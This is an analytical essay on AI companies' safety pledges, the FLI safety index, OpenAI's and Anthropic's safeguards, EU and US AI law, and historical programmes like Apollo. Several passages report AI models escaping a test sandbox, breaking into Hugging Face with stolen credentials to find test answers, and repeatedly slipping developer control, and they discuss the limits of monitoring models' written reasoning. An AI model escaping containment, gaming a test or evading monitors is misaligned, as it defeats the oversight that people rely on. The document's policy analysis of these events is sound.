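Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they would support a pause in some circumstances. According to the Future of Life Institute, each wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of them offered to go first or defined what would start or end the pause.

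### How far to trust the index

In February 2026, the institute that runs the index launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for stricter AI laws. It has also promoted a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until scientists agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns. One of them, David Krueger, called companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

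The campaigning also affects the scoring. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey and another for endorsing the statement on superintelligence. Information sharing counts for a sixth of the overall grade, so if the reviewers weighted its indicators equally, these two would account for at most 0.14 points on the index's 4.3-point scale. Anthropic scored 2.66 and Mistral 0.33, so the two indicators cannot explain that gap. The reviewers' views could have made the grades harsher for everyone, but outsiders cannot check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

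Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. It told Axios that its customers could build in the safety controls they needed, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone was itself a risk. This is a reasonable argument against some of the indicators, but Mistral could still publish an explanation of which dangers it tests for before releasing a model it can never recall.

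The grades are also a poor guide to whether companies' conduct is getting worse. OpenAI fell from C+ in December 2025 to C, but the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use in between. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the December results, had already described companies' practices as well short of emerging global standards.

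The finding about weakened pledges is stronger than the grades because it does not depend on the reviewers' weighting, and anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework. But it is evidence only about promises, and a company that weakens its promise to pause might still pause.

### OpenAI stops training twice

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement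 learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI said that stronger security had caused great expense and delay, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out a weakness in monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company knew this and had designed its training to reduce the risk.

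Five weeks later the company had to stop again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August OpenAI had listed internet isolation among the controls it was putting in place, so those controls were either unfinished or inadequate. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the most advanced training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

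These pauses are the best evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down without waiting for its rivals. But they were short, came after something had gone wrong, and covered only part of the company's work. Nearly everything the public knows about them comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic made a more precise promise, which made it easier to check. Its policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects improvement in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves people less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives.

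In the public version of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had access to a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

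The public sentence was consistent with the estimate of 1.97 but omitted its uncertainty, which mattered a great deal because the threshold was two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its finding on the same risk, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

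METR then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described this as developing AI around twice as quickly as a year ago, a broader claim than METR's. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought it already had. On 10 November the company amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. It did not concede that it had met the threshold in July.

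The public knows about the difference between the two versions only because Anthropic let an outsider read the private one. A company that shows its evidence to nobody cannot be caught understating it, so comparing companies by the number of faults outsiders have found would penalise the more open ones. Anthropic has also reported its own failures. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, which shows that a company can break a safety promise for months without knowing it.

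### Vague wording, weak checks and escape clauses

The 2023 commitments were often too vague to test. Companies promised, for example, to empower their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children, without specifying what would count as doing so. Vagueness was one of the main reasons the two scorers disagreed on almost a quarter of their scores. The commitments also covered only future models. In the July 2023 version, these were models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company behind the leaders could have launched several new models without any being covered.

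Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that vague wording preserves companies' bargaining power with regulators and competitors, while precise triggers limit managers' discretion. Safety frameworks still rarely contain numerical thresholds. Anthropic's factor of two is an exception, and METR could criticise the August report so specifically because it could compare the report with that number.

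The White House created no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they did about each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it. The index's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

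Outside evaluators also work on terms that the company agrees to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the later assessment, METR had much deeper access and the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

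Clauses that release a company from its promise when competitors behave badly are easier to justify than the index's reviewers acknowledge. If one company stops alone, a less careful rival may take the lead. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that managers would abandon under pressure. But conditional promises work only if companies can see what the others are doing. If they can't, each may believe that a rival has already broken its promise, and a rumour could be enough to make them all lapse.

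### A game with two firms

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, can show why competition weakens promises. Suppose two firms have both promised to test their models thoroughly before release. Each can keep its promise or quietly break it to launch sooner. The table shows what each would gain, with firm A's gain first. The numbers are invented, and only their order and the differences between them matter.

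| | Firm B keeps its promise | Firm B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A breaks its promise** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B keeps its promise, company A gets 4 points by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 1 point by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. A therefore gets one point more by breaking its promise whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both break their promises and get 1 point each, when they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. This can happen even if both companies are honest and care about safety.

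Now suppose someone might catch and penalize a firm that breaks its promise. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. Breaking the promise gains the firm one extra point, so the firm does better to keep it only if the expected penalty is greater than one point.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to make keeping the promise pay |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 20 |
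| 20% | More than 5 |
| 50% | More than 2 |
| 100% | More than 1 |

With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 5, which is more than the 4 points a firm could win by being the only one to break its promise. Taking away the firm's gain would not be enough, because four times out of five nobody would notice the breach. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% reduces the necessary penalty from 5 to 2, so better inspection can replace harsh punishment. The 2023 commitments carried no legal penalty and no one monitored them, so both the penalty and the chance of detection were low. The main consequence of breaking them was damage to a company's reputation.

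A penalty also deters less if it sometimes falls on firms that kept their promises. If a firm has a 20% chance of punishment when it breaks a promise and a 10% chance when it keeps it, breaking the promise adds only 10 percentage points of risk, so the penalty has to exceed 10 times what the firm gains by breaking it. Scores based on public documents carry this risk because a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed.

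Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which can help them keep their promises. Suppose each firm keeps its promises until it catches the other breaking one, then breaks its own for good. If firms always notice a breach, each does better to keep its word as long as it values the next round more than a third as much as the current one. If they notice only 20% of breaches and cannot infer the rest from their own results, that threshold rises to about 71%. In general, keeping promises is the better choice when 2pd > 1 − d, where p is the chance of detection and d is the value placed on the next round relative to the current one. A company that expects the race for advanced AI to end soon will put little value on later rounds, so fear of retaliation will do little to restrain it.

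OpenAI's pauses do not fit the simplest version of this game, because the company slowed down even though its rivals had not agreed to. One explanation is that the security incident changed the payoffs by making it look dangerous for OpenAI itself to continue, so it had reason to stop without any outside penalty. That would also explain why it stopped only after an incident. A company would have much less reason to stop if the harm fell mostly on the public.

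### The coordination gap

Mengesha thinks companies' frameworks also have an important "coordination gap". They concentrate on preventing disasters by testing models, restricting their use and holding back releases, but contain very little about how companies, cloud providers, governments and operators of power grids or hospitals would act together if prevention failed. For example, current frameworks have no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of a company's computers and then does nothing obviously harmful. The organisations involved might have to discuss that situation for the first time during the emergency.

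He attributes the gap to incentives. If a company slows its development or funds an emergency team it may never use, it bears the burden, but everyone benefits, including its competitors. Each company therefore has a reason to leave these measures to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. In climate experiments he cites, people cooperated much less when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

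His remedy is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios, and each company or agency would file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and everyone would then practise them. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post bonds, money they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

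Mengesha suggests that openness alone, without legal commitments, may be enough to improve coordination substantially. It would not be enough in the game above, where firm A gains a point by breaking its promise even if it is certain that B will keep its own. But suppose a firm that breaks its promise alone gets only 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers leave a company that breaks its promise when its rival does not. Each firm then does better by doing whatever the other does, and should keep its promise if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Publishing credible plans could raise that confidence from 40% to 60%, which would lead both firms to keep their promises without any penalty for breaking them.

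The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies would pause if their rivals did. Their public support for a joint pause is what one would expect from firms willing to do so, but firms that wanted credit for a pause they never expected to happen might say the same. A verifiable agreement would help distinguish them, because a company that refused to sign even when it could check on its rivals would probably keep going if they stopped. The accord that six American firms signed at the White House in September 2026 may provide some evidence.

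Mengesha accepts that organisations might file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out, the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described in 1977. He also accepts that companies or officials could capture the process of choosing scenarios, and that the registry might give people false confidence. He considers a global agreement unrealistic for now and would start with single countries or small groups of companies. He describes the leading frameworks as containing firm commitments to halt, citing versions from 2023 and 2025. However, the institute's reviewers concluded in 2026 that four companies had weakened theirs. If companies can rewrite their own triggers, a registry would need to record the changes as well as the plans.

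The bonds come closest to providing the penalty that the 2023 commitments lacked. But a bond does not make a broken promise more likely to be detected. If the chance of detection were 20%, the bond would still have to be worth more than five times what a firm gains by breaking its promise. Someone would also have to establish that the trigger had been met, and Anthropic and its outside evaluator could not agree on whether the company had crossed a threshold of two when one of the figures was 1.97.

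## Does turning promises into law close the gap?

By December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 were in force, and both placed safety duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Both laws let a public authority seek fines, which the 2023 promises to the White House did not. But the EU has postponed a large part of its law because the bodies preparing for it were late. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

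### The links in the European chain

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, was due in December 2026. The next tier, high-risk uses, includes software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Companies that make these systems have to manage their risks, check the data behind them and make human oversight possible.

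Several bodies have to act before a company can be sure what its duties under the EU AI Act mean. Each of the 27 member states names the authorities that will inspect companies and fine them. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, turn broad requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy into technical specifications. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted, authorities presume it has complied. The Commission also writes guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

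| Link in the chain | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2025 | The Commission published it in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began |
| Naming of national authorities | August 2025 | Many countries missed the date |
| Technical standards | April 2025 | Unfinished in November 2025 |
| Guidance on what is high-risk | February 2026 | The Commission missed the date |
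| Power to fine makers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Began on time |
| Duties on high-risk uses | August 2026 | Legislators postponed them to December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Legislators postponed them to August 2028 |

The original law set a deadline for companies that did not depend on the earlier steps being finished. When the standards were delayed, companies still had a deadline but no specification to follow. OMB's late guidance had put American agencies in the same position in 2023.

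In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties once the standards and guidance were ready, or on a final date if they were not. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that what the duties require did not change, and that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between postponing the duties again and enforcing them while companies can only guess how to comply.

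### The case for delay

The European Parliament's announcement of the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), presented the postponement as help for companies in complying, with the law's main provisions intact. The Commission justified the delay by pointing to the missing standards. Without them, each company would have to pay lawyers to interpret the law, and two countries might judge the same hiring tool differently. A company that built its system around its own reading might have to rebuild it when the standard appeared. Small companies would suffer most, because much of the cost is the same whatever a firm's size. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission put the extra cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. Banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather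 from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

Some critics of the law thought the delay did too little. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued that the act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said they only gave Brussels more time (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

Missing standards are a strong reason to delay duties that depend on a technical measure, such as how accurate a system must be. They are a weaker reason to delay duties that a company can perform without one, such as keeping records or naming a person who can overrule the system. Legislators postponed both kinds, so job applicants and borrowers will wait 16 more months for the protections. Companies that prepared on time spent money that their slower competitors have so far saved.

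### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission's AI Office enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, makers of these models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

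The code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing is optional, but companies that decline are still bound by the act and must show in some other way that they comply. The Commission's first list, from August 2025, had more than two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

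Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework with its own risk levels and sends it to the AI Office. It has to publish a summary only where that helps to manage the risk, so whether a company has signed is a poor guide to what the public will see. Meta, which had refused to sign, had a published framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's index found none from Mistral, which had signed.

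The AI Office could not penalise anyone for the first year, until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

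In September the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate, met to discuss enforcement priorities, recent incidents and joint inspections. In *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa wrote that the agenda read like that of a regulator already handling cases. But an agenda is weak evidence, and four months is too short for a contested case to end in a fine. The Commission had acted sooner against the social network X, opening an investigation in January 2026 over sexual images made with xAI's Grok chatbot. It did so under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that was already in force.

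### California's duty to keep your own promise

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. It must not make materially false statements about whether it is following the framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

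California's AI safety law lets each company set its own danger thresholds, so in effect it makes the company's own promise enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, but signed this one after industry lobbying had softened it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that safety and liability provisions were given up to pass it.

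In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had already broken the law. OpenAI had treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as high-risk for hacking. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. A court could decide which reading is right, but OpenAI wrote the wording and benefits from its ambiguity.

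The July incident, described in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, exposed a different weakness. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters off, on machines whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one that was online. They reasoned that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

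Under SB 53, a company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. KQED found that the definition covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, but excludes the sort of test OpenAI was running. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. KQED noted that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong, but said the work was not finished.

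The European code is stricter on this point. It gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the AI Office could not enforce it until about two weeks after Hugging Face announced the breach.

### Older laws did the work

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, while also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Pennsylvania's attorney general was among a group from 15 states that demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

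Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, both legal grounds much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and it seeks damages and a court order to stop the risky activity. OpenAI responded that Attorney General Rob Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the figure of 80 is accurate and few of those episodes hurt anyone, most of them probably fell outside SB 53's reporting rule.

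Bonta, the Commission in the Grok case and the Commerce Department in June all used general powers they already had, which came with lawyers, procedures and past cases. These powers are a poor substitute for a safety rule, though, because they mostly work after the damage is done. Public nuisance law, for example, doesn't specify how a developer should isolate a test machine.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and sets up an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The office addresses a problem Europe ran into, where rules were in place before anyone had the job of enforcing them.

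The sponsors of these laws do not think the laws are enough. In September, legislators behind the New York, California and Illinois measures called the recent behaviour of AI agents alarming and urged companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

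### One objection in the Senate

On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would mandate safety reviews, by unanimous consent. A single objection can block a bill under that procedure, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. Belmore (2026) cites Warner's office for this account in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Two weeks earlier John Kennedy, a Republican, had also sought unanimous consent for his AI "kill switch" bill, and the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

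Under unanimous consent, any one of the 100 senators can block a bill. Even if each were 99% likely to let it through, independently of the others, it would pass only 37% of the time. A blocked bill can still come to an ordinary vote, but that takes floor time and usually the support of 60 senators. That looked unlikely. On the day Cruz objected, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported doubts that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with AI executives at the White House and pledged "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

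The federal drafts circulating go further than SB 53. Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House draft would require published frameworks and two outside audits a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both would override state AI laws, the House draft for three years. If the override began before federal officials had written their rules, developers could spend part of those three years under neither state AI laws nor the new federal rules.

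### Do fines change what companies do?

The table applies the rule from the two-firm game to an invented company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The chance that anyone notices a breach is 20%, so a fine deters the company only if it is more than five times what the company would gain from the breach.

| Law | Largest fine | Largest gain it would outweigh | The same gain in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
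| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | 5 minutes |
| House draft, 30-day breach | $30 million | $6 million | Under 3 hours |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | $600 million | $120 million | About 2 days |

If breaking a rule lets the company launch a month early, none of these fines would be enough to outweigh the gain. The comparison is rough, because revenue is not profit and a prosecutor might charge many violations, while the table assumes one. The AI Office can also order a model off the European market, which could cost the company far more than the fine.

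A $1 million fine under SB 53 may be plenty to make a company publish a framework, since anyone can check whether it has. It is much harder to check whether engineers followed the framework during a particular test, so the law will probably get frameworks published more reliably than it changes how companies behave.

Even the effect on documents is hard to show. All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had published a framework, and none of the four foreign ones had. But the American companies had all published theirs before SB 53 took effect, so the law may not explain the difference.

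### Frameworks written to be easy to keep

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. This may be why four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause by mid-2026, but the dates only partly support that explanation. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its firm commitment in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect, citing competition.

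Anthropic's handling of the law is better evidence. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its older safety policy would remain voluntary. It explained that the voluntary policy could go beyond what the law required. That is reasonable, but this arrangement also lets a company keep its more ambitious commitments in a document it never has to defend in court. Comparing the two kinds of document across companies would show how common this is. If the legal versions are consistently vaguer about the same dangers, the law is encouraging careful drafting more than careful testing.

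The government could remove that incentive by writing the standards itself, so that a company gains nothing by promising little. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for this and for mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter argues that companies cannot be trusted to set the rules that protect the public, but it does not say who would write the standards or how long that would take. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, and two and a half years later it cited their absence as a reason for delay.

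## How did Apollo, Operation Warp Speed and SEMATECH hold agencies and firms to one plan?

A government can get companies to follow its plan by paying for the work, as well as by passing laws or asking for promises. The United States did this for the Apollo moon landings in the 1960s, for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 under Operation Warp Speed, and for SEMATECH, a research body that American chip makers formed in 1987. Researchers call this mission-oriented policy, a coordinated package of public measures aimed at one defined goal by a set date. SEMATECH fits the definition loosely, because its goal was broad and it had no single deadline.

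The OECD's *Mission-oriented innovation*, a guide for public officials, lists three things that usually support a mission: a body to run it, money for a range of projects, and outcome-based procurement, in which the government buys a result and largely leaves the method to the supplier. As the buyer, a government can write the specification, send people to watch the work and stop paying, powers that a regulator may lack.

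| | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Land people on the moon by the end of the 1960s | 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, the first by January 2021 | Better American chip-making technology |
| What the government paid for | Rockets, spacecraft and launches | Trials, factory capacity and doses | About half of a joint research budget |
| Public money, in the prices of the time | $25.4 billion | At least $20 billion by March 2021 | Up to $100 million a year |
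| Who directed the work | One office at NASA | The companies, under contracts with a joint health and defence team | The member companies |

### Apollo's programme office

Companies built most of Apollo's hardware for NASA. Each company, university and NASA field centre had its own idea of how to do the job, according to *The Program Management Concept*, a history of how NASA ran the programme. Costs were also rising. In 1963 NASA reorganised its Office of Manned Space Flight under a new head, George Mueller, and that December he brought in Samuel Phillips, an air force general, who soon became director of Apollo (NASA, *The Apollo Spacecraft*, 2023).

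Phillips had run the programme that built the Minuteman nuclear missile. At NASA he set up what *The Program Management Concept* calls an "omnipotent program office". A programme office is a single unit with the budget and authority to direct everyone working on a mission. Phillips's office kept the linked schedules for the whole of Apollo, prepared its budgets and controlled changes to its design. He reported to Mueller, who reported to NASA's head, James Webb.

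The most important of Phillips's methods was configuration control, under which nobody changes an agreed design without central approval. Engineers first agree on a baseline of drawings, weights and connections that everyone will build to. Anyone who then wants a change has to tell a board how it would affect performance, cost and schedule, and wait for a decision. The boards were necessary because a heavier spacecraft might need a more powerful rocket, which another company was building. In May 1964 Phillips ordered every NASA centre involved to set up such a board, and NASA eventually had five levels of them for the main spacecraft.

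Each board was a clearance point, and the theory that Pressman and Wildavsky drew from Oakland suggests that so many of them should have stalled the programme. They didn't, partly because all the boards answered to the same chain of command, so Phillips could settle disputes between them. People also needed approval only to depart from the plan, so work went on as planned until a board agreed to a change, whereas in Oakland nothing happened until everyone had said yes.

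Even so, the system was slow to take hold inside NASA, although the office behind it had full control of the budget. Phillips expected NASA's engineers to resist it, and he drew up a list of 55 control posts that he wanted air force officers to fill, according to an air force history on DVIDS, the US military's media service. The launch centre in Florida had trouble fitting the new rules onto work already under way, and announced plans to adopt them only in September 1965, 16 months after Phillips issued them (*Moonport*, a history of the launch site).

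Headquarters also needed to know what was happening in the factories. Webb hired General Electric specialists to monitor the work for it, and some went to NASA's centres and contractors' plants to help ensure the hardware was good, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft. A new division of the telephone company AT&T supplied engineers to advise on technical decisions, so Webb and his deputies did not have to rely on the builders' opinions.

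### The Phillips review and the fire

By late 1965 North American Aviation was behind schedule and over budget on Apollo's command and service module, the spacecraft that would carry the astronauts, and on the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. Phillips led a team that spent two weeks examining North American, and NASA's *Phillips Report* reproduces what he sent the company's president, Lee Atwood, that December.

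The company's cost estimate for ten rocket stages had more than tripled, and the first spacecraft meant for a crew was more than a year behind schedule. Each department set its own tasks, schedules and budget, and the company's programme managers directly controlled less than half of the labour on their own programmes. The engineering departments were not following the configuration procedures that the company had agreed with NASA. NASA's inspectors caught many defects that the company's inspectors had missed.

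North American's managers were also revising their targets to match what had happened. "Plans are changed to reflect performance," Phillips's team wrote, so comparing work against the plan would reveal very little. The company had adopted NASA's procedures without practising them, a pattern that Meyer and Rowan later described in other organisations as decoupling. Phillips could establish this because he had the right to send people into the company. An official who read only its progress reports would have had trouble seeing it.

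Making the company change was harder. Phillips wrote that NASA had "been forced to accept" late deliveries, poorer hardware and higher costs. Nobody else was building a command module, and by 1965 NASA could not have switched suppliers without losing years, so it had much less power over the company than its budget implied. Phillips asked Atwood to propose remedies by the end of January, and described his own ideas for reorganising the company as suggestions rather than orders.

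On 27 January 1967 a fire broke out in a command module during a launch-pad rehearsal and killed astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Investigators never identified the exact source of ignition, but the cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch quickly.

In its 1965 review, the programme office found serious trouble at a main contractor. The review had little direct bearing on the fire, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo summarising it. It is more useful as evidence of who knew about the problems. The news went to Mueller and Atwood but not to the people who oversaw the programme office. Webb was apparently unaware of the review until after the fire, and NASA had not told Congress about the problems as fully as the law required.

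Apollo's management system was built mainly around time, money and technical performance. Phillips carried out his review to find out why work was late and over budget. Mueller argued that slowing the pace would raise costs, because NASA would have to pay its workforce for longer. *Searching for Order* quotes him urging the centres to do today's work today "and some of tomorrow's work also", though he said they should not sacrifice reliability. But the council that heard from Phillips every month about plans and costs also certified that the spacecraft was safe for a crew, according to an appendix to NASA's fire investigation, so the people who judged its safety were also responsible for getting it to the moon on time.

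After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA redesigned the hatch, removed much of the flammable material, and flew no crew until October 1968. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reviews hazards at NASA and has no deadlines of its own. Apollo kept its change boards and landed on the Moon in July 1969, within the original deadline. This suggests that a strong programme office can also deliver safety if safety is a separate requirement and people who are not responsible for the schedule check it. One accident in one programme cannot establish how much of the improvement came from the new oversight and how much from the shock of three deaths.

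Apollo is also weak evidence about companies that have other customers. NASA was practically the only buyer of moon rockets, so a contractor that disliked its terms had almost no one else to sell to. Everyone could also see whether the mission had succeeded.

### Paying for vaccines before anyone knew they worked

The government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department. It had no equivalent of Phillips's office. Moncef Slaoui, a former executive of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, led the science, and an army general, Gustave Perna, ran operations. The Defense Department signed most of the large contracts on HHS's behalf.

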